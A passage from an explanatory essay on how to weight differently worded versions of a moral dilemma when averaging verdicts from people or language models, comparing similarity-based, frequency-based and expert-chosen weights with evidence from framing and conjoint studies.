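Procaccia and colleagues designed their weights for replies, or for pairs of a question and a reply. Extending the method to paraphrases of a moral case would mean treating each wording as a point and using its share of the space as w_f in the averaged verdict. This requires a record of the wordings. The text of a reply stays in the dataset, so a developer can still measure how similar it is to others, but they can't do this for the summary a rater read if nobody recorded which one it was.

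Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, come closer to this use. They want to weight the tasks in a benchmark, where several similar tasks can dominate the average score, and they mention the questions in online voting guides as another application. They also criticise the nearest-region weights, which can give very different weights to items that are almost identical. In the square, for example, the original gets 0.025 and its near-duplicate gets 0.395. If the duplicate were exact, each would get 0.1875. Shifting that exact duplicate left by 0.01 would lower the original's weight to 0.0025 and raise the duplicate's to about 0.377.

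An uneven split like this has little effect on an averaged verdict if near-duplicate wordings get almost the same judgments. It matters more if someone can choose where to place a new wording, because a carefully positioned paraphrase could take nearly all the weight from the original.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose a kind of local voting instead. Every point in the space within a fixed radius of at least one item has a vote, which is split equally among the items within that radius. An item's weight is its share of the total vote. Near-duplicates get similar weights because they receive votes from almost the same points.

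Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that no method can have every property one might want. Suppose one wording stands alone and three others form a tight cluster some distance away. It seems natural to give half the weight to the lone wording and half to the cluster, however many near-duplicates the cluster contains. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each one sixth. But if two are almost identical and the third is slightly apart, the same reasoning within the cluster gives the third one quarter and the other two one eighth each. Wordings that are nearly indistinguishable can therefore get weights that differ by a factor of two, however tight the cluster is. They keep the requirement that similar items get similar weights, and so let a new near-duplicate take weight from its close neighbours, as long as it barely affects items further away.

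### What the similarity weights depend on

Both methods leave choices to the researcher, and those choices can decide the verdict. In the earlier example, four "kill one" wordings each draw 40% approval and one "save five" wording draws 70%, so the weighted average exceeds 50% when "save five" has more than a third of the weight. Suppose a similarity measure places the "kill one" wordings on a line at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and the "save five" wording at 1.

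| Method | Choice by the researcher | Weight on "save five" | Averaged verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | None, once the list is fixed | 20% | 46% |
| Nearest region | Space runs from 0 to 1 | 47% | 54% |
| Nearest region | Space runs from −1 to 1 | 23.5% | 47% |
| Local voting | Radius of 0.005 | 20% | 46% |
| Local voting | Radius of 0.3 | 48% | 54% |
| Local voting | Radius of 10 | 23% | 47% |

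Extending the space to −1 makes room for wordings harsher than "kill", such as "butcher". Nobody has tested any, but the nearest-region method assigns their part of the space to the closest "kill one" wording, which is enough to reverse the majority. Procaccia and colleagues also had to choose how far the space should extend in their Paris example. They first used a cube in 1,500 dimensions, though they concede that much of it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. Romance still came first when they repeated the analysis with a space closer to the observed replies, so the choice of space doesn't always change the result.

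Local voting requires a radius, though not a boundary. The weights are equal if the radius is so small that no two wordings share any voters, and nearly equal if it is so large that almost every voter is within reach of all the wordings. The four "kill one" wordings count as versions of one description only at an intermediate radius, so choosing the radius means deciding how similar two wordings must be to count as duplicates.

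The similarity measure raises the same problem. Researchers often use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar numbers. An embedding might group the five wordings by what they describe, or by whether they are questions or statements. If each group gets half the weight, the first grouping gives a majority in favour and the second a majority against, so the result depends on the partition, as it does with equal weighting. Berriaud and Wattenhofer explicitly leave the distance measure to the user, and Halpern and colleagues note that Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and space.

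A good similarity measure would place two wordings close together only if people judge them alike, which is roughly what the robustness theorem assumes. Measures of textual similarity may not do that. "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store" differ by one word, yet the US models that Elkins and Chun tested supported the robbery far more often under the second. If an embedding placed these sentences close together, the method would make them share weight as near-duplicates, even though their verdicts differ more than those of most pairs. A researcher could measure similarity by the verdicts instead, but then the weights would depend on the answers they are meant to average. Two wordings that independently drew the same verdict would count as one, and a wording that drew a different verdict from all the others would gain weight for that reason.

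## Should wordings count by how often people use them?

Similarity-based weights depend on a measure that the researcher chooses, whereas how often people use each wording is a fact about the world. A natural argument for weighting by frequency is that a conclusion should hold for the situations to which someone will apply it. If nine in ten people who face a moral question meet it in the same wording, an average that gives this wording a fifth of the weight describes hardly anyone's situation. Frequency weighting sets the weights to match the *target distribution*, which is the mix of framings to which a researcher wants a conclusion to apply.

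The psychologist Egon Brunswik made the same argument about experiments in general. Psychologists already used sampling statistics to generalise from some people to others. In a 1956 passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) quotes, Brunswik argued that they should also sample situations from a well-defined "ecology", so that the results would generalise to it. He called this method *representative design*. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes two ways to do it. A researcher can draw stimuli at random from the environment or construct stimuli that preserve its properties.

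*Which world should be represented in representative design?* (Hoffrage and Hertwig, 2006) describes an early example, a 1944 study by Brunswik. He had someone interrupt a graduate student during her daily activities, on the street, on campus and at home, and ask what was most conspicuous to her at that moment. Brunswik conceded that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but thought it more representative than any laboratory design could be. The equivalent for moral judgment would be to collect descriptions of a case in the proportions in which people actually come across them.

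### Averaging over political candidates

The closest worked-out case comes from political science. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between invented profiles, such as two election candidates, whose attributes vary at random. Researchers estimate how much one attribute matters, averaged over the others. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) distinguishes two such averages. The *uniform* average gives every combination of the other attributes the same weight, while the *population* average weights each combination by how common it is in a target population.

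A review of articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 found that 88% used equal weights throughout. Fewer than 4% of conjoint studies gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution they used. The 2014 article that proposed this kind of average recommended equal weights as a default, unless a researcher had a strong substantive reason to prefer others.

To show how the choice of weights can affect a result, de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden on whether voters discriminate against women. Each of 1,583 people saw ten pairs of candidates for Congress or the presidency and chose one candidate from each pair. The candidates varied in 13 attributes, including gender, party, age and policy positions. With equal weights, being a woman made almost no difference to whether a candidate for Congress was chosen.

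But with equal weights, two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans in Congress. De la Cuesta and colleagues therefore weighted characteristics by how common they were among actual legislators, separately for each party.

| Weights on the other attributes | Effect of being a woman on a congressional candidate's support, in percentage points | 95% interval |
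|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| As among Republican legislators | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| As among Democratic legislators | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

The average of roughly zero had hidden a disadvantage for women with typical Republican profiles and an advantage for women with typical Democratic ones. Party itself explained less than a fifth of the gap between the equal-weight and Democratic figures. The rest came from many small differences in other attributes.

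The intervals in the last two rows of the table are too narrow to reflect the full uncertainty. De la Cuesta and colleagues obtained these rows by fitting a statistical model to the original answers, treating the model as true, and simulating new experiments with realistic candidates. When they estimated the effects directly from the original data, they got effects in the same direction but with much wider intervals. For both offices combined, the direct estimates were −2.87 and +2.84 points, and both intervals included zero.

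Adjusting the weights after an experiment makes the average less precise because it then relies more heavily on some answers than others. A standard formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each answer's weight. If 1,000 people answer, half under each of two wordings, and the researcher then reweights the wordings to 90% and 10%, the average is only about as precise as one based on 610 equally weighted answers. A researcher who knows the target distribution in advance can get a more precise average by assigning wordings in those proportions from the start.

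For presidential candidates, the choice of weights made little difference. With equal weights, being a woman lowered a candidate's support by 2.42 points. Weighting by the attributes of real politicians gave similar estimates, even though those attributes are just as far from a uniform mix. The weights matter only if the effect of gender varies with a candidate's other attributes, just as weights on wordings matter only if verdicts differ between wordings.

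### Profiles differ in substance

Candidates with different policies are different candidates, so a voter can consistently prefer a woman among typical Democrats and a man among typical Republicans. The figures for the two parties measure different preferences, and both can be correct. Someone interested in Republican primaries should use the Republican weights.

By assumption, framings do not change what is at stake. If a majority favours the sure programme in the disease problem when most texts say "saved", but opposes it when most say "die", the two results can't both be the group's judgment of the programme. Each result correctly predicts how people would answer after reading that mix of texts, but doesn't show which wording, if either, reveals what they think.

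Suppose nine in ten of the bathroom scales in a town read 2 kg too high and the rest are accurate. Weighting the scales by how often people use them predicts the number a resident will see well, but overestimates the resident's weight by 1.8 kg. Frequent use doesn't make a scale accurate. Moral views are harder to measure than weight, since a person certainly has a weight but may not have a settled view about the disease programmes.

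So the political example supports only part of the case for frequency weighting. It shows that equal weights can give results for a mix of cases that doesn't occur in reality, and that researchers should name the population their conclusions are about, but not that the most common wording deserves the most trust.

### Counting the wordings

A researcher who wants frequency weights has to estimate them. Scherrer and colleagues gave up on estimating them for their question forms because it would require a model of how users typically ask. Three obvious sources for an estimate are collections of published text, logs of users' questions, and the probability a language model gives each phrasing.

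All three raise the problem of what to count. A full description of a moral case is long, and people rarely repeat one word for word. The exact sentences of the disease problem appear in print many times, but mostly in discussions of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, which tend to quote both versions, so counting them would show how psychologists write about framing. The researcher must instead count types of wording, such as descriptions that mention deaths and descriptions that mention rescues, and so has to decide which wordings belong to the same type.

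Weighting by frequency also leaves the average dependent on which wordings the researcher tests. In the earlier invented example, four "kill one" wordings each draw 40% approval and one "save five" wording draws 70%. Suppose each "kill one" wording makes up 10% of real descriptions of the case, "save five" makes up 40%, and untested wordings make up the remaining 20%. Rescaling the tested shares to sum to one gives "save five" half the weight and an average of 55%. If the researcher had tested only one of the "kill one" wordings, the average would have been 64%. Weighting each type of wording by its total frequency, however many examples of it are tested, avoids this problem. The untested 20% could still put the true average anywhere from 44% to 64%.

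A wording also has several features, such as its verb and its narrator, and it is easier to count each feature separately than to count every combination. De la Cuesta and colleagues, who faced the same problem with candidates, show that separate counts are enough to estimate the effect of one attribute if no three attributes interact. Averaging verdicts requires the stronger assumption that no two features interact. Suppose approval is 80% for "save" in the third person and 40% for every other combination of verb and narrator, and that each verb and each narrator appears in half of all texts. Multiplying the separate shares gives each combination a quarter of the weight, for an average of 50%. But if people use "save" only in the first person and "kill" only in the third, the average over real texts is 40%.

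Collections of text are the easiest source to obtain, but they contain what people publish, which may differ from how they talk or ask for advice. The researcher must also decide whose speech counts. Suppose hospital leaflets use "saved" in 70% of their descriptions of disease programmes and newspapers use it in 40%. With the percentages from the disease problem, support for the sure programme is 57% when weighted by the leaflets' usage and 42% when weighted by the newspapers'. There are several defensible ways to combine the two sources into a measure of how often people use a wording. Counting texts gives more weight to the source that publishes more, while counting readers favours the one with the larger audience. Counting each author once gives a columnist and an occasional letter writer equal weight. A news agency report that 200 websites reprint could count once, 200 times or once per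 reader.

**Logs of users' questions** are the closest match if the aim is to describe a particular chatbot in use. The company that runs the chatbot usually holds them, and privacy limits what it can share. They cover only that product's users, and someone who asks a hundred questions counts a hundred times unless the researcher decides otherwise. People who use different wordings also often have different dilemmas. A user who writes "I abandoned my mother" may have done something worse than one who writes "I moved out". The relevant weight for a wording is how often people use it to describe the case being studied, which can be very different from how often it appears across all questions.

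**A language model's probabilities** are available for any wording, including those too rare to find in a collection of text. The model multiplies the probabilities of a sentence's successive tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer sentences tend to get much lower values. If every token has a probability of 0.2, a five-token wording is 125 times as probable as an eight-token one and gets over 99% of the weight. If the shorter wording draws 40% approval and the longer one 70%, the averaged verdict is about 40%. Using the average probability per token corrects for length, which gives the two wordings equal weight and a verdict of 55%.

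The probability a language model gives a wording also depends on the preceding text and on the model's training. Developers train chatbots to write replies, so a chatbot's probabilities may be a poor guide to how users phrase questions. At best they reflect the mix of texts in the training data, which is another weighting that nobody chose for this purpose. If the same model also judges the case, its training affects both the weights and the verdicts.

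De la Cuesta and colleagues lacked complete data even for politicians, whose characteristics are public record. Their experiment was about candidates, but for many attributes there were data only on those who had won, so they used elected legislators instead. They found no usable data for one attribute, a candidate's most notable character trait, and kept equal weights for it. The results barely changed when they replaced the figures for race, gender and experience with data on all candidates. A researcher can run a similar check on wordings by computing the averaged verdict twice, using frequencies from two different sources.

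### Speakers choose their words for a reason

The main objection to frequency weighting is that people do not pick wordings at random. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie call two framings *information equivalent* if the speaker's use of one rather than the other gives a listener no information relevant to the choice. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, so that each is true exactly when the other is, without being information equivalent.

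In one of their experiments, which Sher and McKenzie describe again in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, some participants had a die with five black sides and one white, while others had the reverse. Each rolled the die six times and reported the result by completing a sentence about one of the colours. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of those with mostly white dice reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with mostly black dice. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

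A listener can use this habit to infer which kind of die was rolled. If both kinds are equally likely, someone who hears "black three times out of six" should put the chance that the die was mostly white at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. For someone who hears "white three times out of six", which describes the same rolls, the chance is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%.

Speakers' choice of wording can also reveal their attitudes. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team's record after reading that the team was either superb or hopeless. Both versions gave the same numbers of successes and failures, but people were more likely to report the successes if they had read that the team was superb. If moral language works the same way, how often people use a wording partly measures how many of them already hold the view that goes with it.

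Sher and McKenzie's preliminary results on the disease problem make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Participants read a full account of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then described the programmes for a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of people saved. Of those who preferred the gamble, 48% did. If a share s of the speakers prefers the sure programme, the frequency of "saved" is therefore 0.48 + 0.33s. Using this as the weight on "saved" for Tversky and Kahneman's students gives

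V_w = 0.22 + 0.50 × (0.48 + 0.33s) = 0.46 + 0.165s

| Speakers who prefer the sure programme | Frequency of "saved" | Students' averaged verdict for the sure programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 46% |
| 20% | 55% | 49% |
| 40% | 61% | 53% |
| 80% | 74% | 59% |
| 100% | 81% | 63% |

The rows differ only in the opinions of the people who wrote the descriptions, and the students' answers stay the same. The majority reverses once about 24% of the writers prefer the sure programme. The effect is modest, because raising that share by 10 percentage points moves the average by less than 2 points, but it would be enough to decide a close case.

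These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it. The speakers could frame each programme separately and usually described the gamble in mixed terms, whereas Tversky and Kahneman used "saved" or "die" for both programmes. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues say in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025) that nobody has yet established an information-leakage explanation for problems of this kind. The evidence is much stronger for descriptions of a single quantity, such as a treatment's survival rate.

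Speakers may also choose wordings to persuade. Sher and McKenzie's participants were more likely to describe both programmes in terms of lives saved when told to persuade a listener to choose the sure programme than when told to argue for the gamble. Leong (2018) found that when speakers and listeners were in competition, speakers no longer chose frames that reflected their reference point, and listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different frames. How often a wording appears in a political campaign may therefore reflect strategy much more than the case itself.

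Anyone who knows that a researcher will weight wordings by frequency can try to change the weights. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 descriptions of the disease programmes, half with each wording. Adding 137 copies of the "saved" description raises its share past the critical weight of 56%, which gives the sure programme a majority without changing anyone's answer. Removing duplicates would prevent this, but a language model can easily write 137 paraphrases instead. Counting each author once would help only if the researcher could tell real authors from fake accounts.

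Common wordings can also carry assumptions that many speakers would reject if someone pointed them out. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 US adults read a report that girls and boys achieve equally in mathematics, then asked which group is naturally more skilled. One version said that girls do "just as well as" boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and the other made girls the standard. Among the 29% of readers who did not cite these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. A weighted average of these two results shows a majority choosing boys if the first version gets more than about 36% of the weight. The question was factual rather than moral, and the study did not measure how common either wording is. But if people often make boys the standard because they believe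 the stereotype, weighting by frequency would pass that belief on to the average as if it were the readers' own.

A defender could reply that listeners are right to learn from a speaker's choice of words. A doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate may be signalling that the rate is better than usual, and a patient who ignored this would lose useful information. But the choice is informative only because the doctor knows about this particular treatment. If a researcher draws a wording at random, even in the proportions that doctors use, the wording no longer depends on the facts, though readers may still respond as if it did.

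### Predicting answers and learning values

These objections don't apply if the aim of frequency weighting is to predict how a model will answer its users. If users ask each form of the question in proportion w_f and the model answers each form as it did in testing, V_w is by definition the expected share of favourable answers. Users' opinions and tactics belong in the prediction because they affect which forms the model receives.

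The US models' support for the repairman's robbery was 40% under "should" and 98% under "should not". If 95% of real questions used the first form, the expected rate of support would be about 43%, and the equal-weight figure of 69% would be a poor forecast. A company could check its forecast against a later sample of replies, and would need to update it whenever users changed the way they asked.

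Even here, the average can hide how the model responds to the rare form. Out of 100,000 such questions, 5,000 would use that form, and about 4,900 of those would get a reply that counts as support for the robbery. Whoever is responsible for the model may care more about those replies than about the overall rate.

When the goal is to find out what people value, the best argument for weighting wordings by frequency is that people understand familiar wordings better, so their answers are less likely to reflect confusion. This is a good reason to drop a tangled double negative, but it doesn't justify weighting wordings in proportion to their use, because a wording that people use four times as often is not four times as clear.

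A second possibility is that no single verdict exists. McKenzie and colleagues argue that rational people can have incomplete preferences, because their values are imprecise or because they have no principle for deciding between two conflicting values. One description of a case may then make them think of rescue, and another of the wrong of killing. Frequency weighting would settle the conflict by how often people talk about each value. But people may talk most about a value because it is in dispute or in the news, and may rarely mention one they all take for granted.

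Another way to learn whether a difference between wordings reflects someone's values is to show them both wordings and ask. McKenzie and colleagues report that Frisch (1993) did this in two experiments. Among people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the wording, 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same. The rest saw nothing wrong with answering differently. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar split with a slightly modified version of the problem. People who had changed their answers rated doing so as more reasonable than the other participants did, and reading arguments on both sides hardly affected the ratings.

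In that experiment, 71% chose the sure programme when the text described lives saved and 55% when it described deaths. These figures leave out the 47% of participants who failed a difficult comprehension question. A majority chose the sure programme under both wordings, so a researcher who wanted only the majority verdict would not need to know how often people use each one.

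## Can experts choose the right set of wordings?

Frequency weighting passes on whatever made a wording common, including speakers' opinions, tactics and mistakes. With an expert set, researchers or ethicists instead choose wordings they think put the question clearly and fairly. Scherrer and colleagues' three handwritten templates are a small expert set. The main worry is that another, equally careful group of experts might have chosen wordings that lead to a different verdict.

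### How to build an expert set

A designer starts by listing the facts that matter morally. In a case from Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Carl is standing on a pier when he sees a shark swimming towards five people. He could save them by making loud noises to attract the shark, but it would then kill a fisherman swimming in between. The designer might list four facts: the five will die if Carl does nothing, the noise will save them, the fisherman will die as a result, and there is no other way to save the five.

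Even a list this short is open to dispute. A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's post suggested that describing the act as a killing may hint at an intention to kill. Wiegmann replied that Carl's intentions make no difference to whether he should make the noise. A designer who thought intentions mattered would have to add them to the list and state them in every version.

The next step is to write versions that keep these facts fixed. Horvath and Wiegmann's participants all read the same story, which mentioned both the rescue and the death. They then rated the claim that Carl should make loud noises, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The story had already given both outcomes, so neither ending added new information.

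The disease problem is harder to fix. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) discusses Mandel's suggestion that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", in which case the two wordings state different facts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, but a designer could rule it out by writing "exactly 200".

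The designer then balances favourable and unfavourable language. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used two stories, a disease that threatened 800 people and a nuclear meltdown that threatened 600. Each participant read one story in terms of people saved and the other in terms of deaths, in random order, so everyone saw both kinds of language without reading the same story twice.

A designer can also balance a single question by naming every possible answer in it. Landy, Jia and colleagues did this in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), when they asked independent teams to design studies. One of their hypotheses was that people have less trust in negotiators who open with an extreme offer. The teams saw only a neutral version, which asked whether people trust such negotiators more, less or the same.

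Other people should then check that the versions are equivalent, preferably without knowing which verdict each one draws. Landy and colleagues had outside scientists rate, from 0 to 10, how informative a test each team's materials provided. For a wording set, reviewers could read two versions side by side and say whether a consistent judge could have any reason to answer them differently.

Finally, the experts have to set the weights. Symmetry is a reason to weight the orders of the answer options equally, but the experts have to decide the other weights themselves. A natural choice is to give half the weight to favourable descriptions and half to unfavourable ones. This weights the two groups equally, but the experts need to defend dividing the descriptions into those groups.

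### What experts can add

Experts can exclude a misleading wording, whereas equal weighting would count it as much as any other. One of the original questionnaires in Landy and colleagues' project asked people whether they were aware of having automatic prejudices. Its items included "I sometimes have prejudiced feelings", followed by a clause about being unable to prevent them. On average, people agreed. Landy and colleagues later suggested that the questionnaire was flawed because "sometimes" makes agreement easy, the items combined two claims, and no item asked about favourable thoughts.

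An expert who gives such an item a weight of zero can state the reason, and a critic can check it. Anyone who objects to another item can recompute the average without it. Nobody can do this with the weights that a reward model learns from unlabelled data.

But Landy and colleagues described these faults after other teams' questions had produced different results. The items had looked reasonable to the researchers who wrote them.

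### When different teams write the questions

Landy and colleagues' project tested five findings that were unpublished when it began. Fifteen teams took part, and up to 13 of them supplied materials for testing any one finding. The teams writing new materials did not know the original methods or results or see one another's work. Including the originals, there were 64 sets of materials. The researchers randomly assigned more than 15,000 people, in two separate samples, to different sets, so differences in the results were unlikely to come from differences in who answered.

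Different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five questions in the first sample and three in the second. Viganola (2019), in a poster on the project, reports counts for each question that also show effects in opposite directions for three of them.

| Question | Sets that significantly support the original finding | Sets with no significant effect | Sets that significantly oppose it |
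|---|---|---|---|
| Do people report automatic prejudices? | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Do extreme first offers reduce trust? | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Do people morally praise someone who works without needing the money? | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Does a league's ban on performance-enhancing drugs affect moral judgments more than a legal ban? | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Are people who judge by moral rules rather than outcomes happier? | 3 | 10 | 0 |

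The first question is the closest to an averaged verdict, because it asks whether people mostly agree with a statement about themselves. They did on seven sets of questions but not on the other five. Across both samples, the average effect was 0.00. A single team could have reported a clear result in either direction, depending on how it wrote its questions.

Reversals were rarer for the two questions that directly concern moral judgment. Only one set in 13 went significantly against the finding about needless work. The teams also invented their own stories and measures, which gave them more freedom than someone rewording a fixed case, so their results probably vary more than those of several expert sets for one dilemma would. But Landy and colleagues recruited the teams through their own professional networks and limited them to online surveys, which should have made the designs more alike.

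Choosing better designers would not have solved the problem. The teams included graduate students and full professors, but differences between teams explained none of the variation in effects across the five questions. The results also changed little when Landy and colleagues excluded the 18 sets of materials that outside scientists had rated below 5.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, such as cheating or giving to charity. The experiments had 18,123 participants in total. When Huber and colleagues analysed all the experiments in the same way, seven showed at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, and two that it made behaviour better. Each team also rated the quality of ten other designs, but the ratings explained almost none of the differences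 in results. The study measured behaviour rather than judgments, but it suggests that expert reviewers cannot easily tell in advance which of two conflicting designs to trust.

### Philosophers are subject to framing too

If training in ethics protected people from framing effects, ethicists would be well placed to recognise a neutral wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether such training protects people from order effects. They gave pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. One pair consisted of two trolley cases, one about diverting the trolley towards one person ("Switch") and the other about pushing someone in front of it ("Push").

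The order changed how many people rated the two acts as morally equivalent. Among philosophers, the share was 54% when Switch came first and 73% when Push did. For other academics, the figures were 55% and 71%. The subgroup of philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics was no less affected by the order, with 50% and 75%.

The order also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. Those who had seen Switch first were more likely to accept the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect. This matters for expert sets because designers need such principles to decide which facts belong on the list. The effect on this doctrine did not recur in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after the other order.

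The later study gave expertise a better chance to help. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The table shows support for the sure programme in the first disease or nuclear story that each person read. The averages and critical weights follow from these percentages.

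| Group | Support under "saved" | Support under "die" | Equal-weight average | Critical weight on "saved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 68% | 21% | 44.5% | 62% |
| Other academics | 57% | 17% | 37% | 82.5% |

The framing effect was about as large for philosophers as for the others, and the philosophers' majority verdict was easier to reverse by changing the weights. Neither the instruction to reflect nor the delay made the effect detectably smaller. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on framing effects or those who said they already had a stable opinion.

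Order had a similar effect. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), all participants gave Switch a mean rating of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The midpoint is 4, so the average judgment moved from mildly good to very slightly bad. The shift was not significantly smaller among philosophers than among other academics.

To compare types of framing, Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each written to test a different effect. The version of the disease problem had the largest effect, and it was the only framing that significantly influenced the philosophers by the usual two-sided test. Laypeople were also significantly influenced by whether the claim about Carl mentioned the swimmers or the fisherman. On this evidence, philosophers may be less affected than laypeople by a simple contrast between saving and killing.

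The evidence for that advantage is weak. Across all five scenarios, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Wiegmann said that the result for Carl's case would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though he would bet on a successful replication. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can predict by reflection alone where philosophers will have an advantage, so a designer would have to test each kind of wording separately.

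The list of answers can also affect verdicts. According to the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer found that philosophers, like other people, were more willing to endorse killing one person to save nine when they had five options than when they had six. Experts choosing a set of wordings should therefore fix the number of options as well as the words.

These experiments do not show that philosophers are bad at choosing wordings. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends ethicists' use of thought experiments against this kind of evidence. Comparing two wordings for bias is also a different task from judging a case under one wording. Someone swayed by "saved" when reading it alone may still notice, on seeing both texts, that they describe the same programme. Answers to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second story, which used the opposite language from the first, were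 closer to an even split, perhaps because having seen both kinds of language partly offset the effect. Telling people to imagine other descriptions did not help, so reviewers of a wording set should see the actual alternatives.

### Why a fixed list may not generalise

Wordings chosen by experts can give the same result every time and still be a poor guide to other wordings. Landy and colleagues ran all 64 sets of materials on a second sample, and the effects correlated at 0.92 with those from the first. When they combined the samples, all five original findings held up with the original materials, but three of the five lacked support across the full range of designs. Repeating a study with the same wordings tests whether those wordings reliably produce the result, but provides little evidence about untried ones.

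The usual margin of error does not reveal this problem because it reflects only uncertainty about who happened to answer. Suppose experts write five wordings of a case, 1,000 people answer each, and approval is 40%, 48%, 55%, 62% and 70%. The equal-weight average is 55%, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 56%, which looks like a secure majority.

Now treat the wordings as a random sample of those that the experts might have written. The standard error of the average is then

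s / √n = 11.7 / √5 ≈ 5.2 percentage points

where s is the standard deviation of the five verdicts and n is the number of wordings. With so few wordings, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 70%. Recruiting more people would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the spread comes from the wordings.

The narrow interval is correct for someone who cares only about these five wordings. A claim about how people judge the case in general needs an interval closer to the wide one. Even that may be too narrow, because experts do not choose wordings at random and rarely define the larger set their choices are supposed to represent.

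### Would more teams help?

One remedy is to have several teams write sets independently and average the results. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, which was 57% larger than the typical standard error of a single experiment. To show how much averaging can help, the table gives the uncertainty about the average effect over all designs of this kind, calculated from these two numbers.

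| Study | Participants | Standard error of the estimated average effect |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 400 | 0.20 |
| One design | 4,000 | 0.17 |
| Ten designs, 400 people each | 4,000 | 0.06 |

Spreading the same 4,000 people over ten designs cuts the uncertainty by almost two thirds, but it does not make the designs agree. If the true effects follow a bell curve around Huber and colleagues' estimated average, about 30% of designs would have an effect in the opposite direction to that average.

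Averaging over teams also requires weights for the teams. According to earlier work cited by Landy and colleagues, researchers who think moral judgment is intuitive tend to use simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think it relies on reasoning tend to use complex ones. Suppose the first kind of team writes sets averaging 56% approval of an act and the second kind writes sets averaging 46%. If every team counts equally, the act gets a majority when more than 40% of the teams are of the first kind, so whoever invites the teams can decide the verdict.

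Huber and colleagues partly avoided this by drawing 50 teams at random from the 95 that had submitted designs. The draw prevented the organisers from choosing among those designs according to the results they expected, but it could not correct for any bias in which teams had applied.

### Opposed experts

Another remedy is to appoint experts who expect different verdicts and require them to agree on the set of wordings. Each side then has a reason to look for loaded language in the other's proposals. A defender of the sacrifice in Carl's case would reject "feeding the fisherman to the shark", and an opponent would reject "rescuing five innocent people" if the text never mentioned the fisherman. A wording that both sides accept is less likely to favour one of them openly.

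Agreement on the weights is less informative, because it may only reflect bargaining. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the sure programme wins if the "saved" wording gets more than 56% of the weight. Suppose one expert asks for 70% and the other for 50%, and they settle on 60%. The sure programme then wins with 52% support. If the second expert had opened with 40%, the midpoint would have been 55% and the programme would have lost with 49.5%, even though the wordings and the students' answers were the same.

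Experts with opposing views can also be swayed by the same wording. Two philosophers who disagree about sacrificing one person to save five may respond in the same way to "saved" and "die", so neither would have a reason to object to those words. Including people who aren't philosophers might reveal some of these shared reactions, although the other academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study showed the same effects.

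### Publishing the weights first

Researchers can also publish the wordings and weights before they collect any answers, so that they can't adjust the set once they know which verdict it gives. Landy and colleagues registered their materials and analyses in advance partly to reduce bias. But researchers who can predict the answers can still choose a favourable set before publishing it.

Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to forecast the effect for each of the 64 sets from the materials alone. The average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the observed effects, partly because the scientists recognised which of the five hypotheses were strong. Individual scientists could also predict differences between sets written for the same question, but only weakly. A designer who wants a particular verdict therefore has some ability to get it by choosing wordings, but not much if they rely on intuition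 alone.

Instead of relying on intuition, a designer with access to the language model can privately test hundreds of wordings, pick five that give the desired average, and then publish them as a plan. Publishing the wordings in advance is therefore much better evidence of neutrality if the researchers fix the set before they have access to the model.

Experts could also publish a large pool of acceptable wordings and select from it by public random draw. This would stop anyone from picking convenient wordings. But if the experts had written more "kill one" wordings than "save five" ones, the average would still tilt towards the "kill one" wordings, just as near-duplicates skew an equally weighted average.

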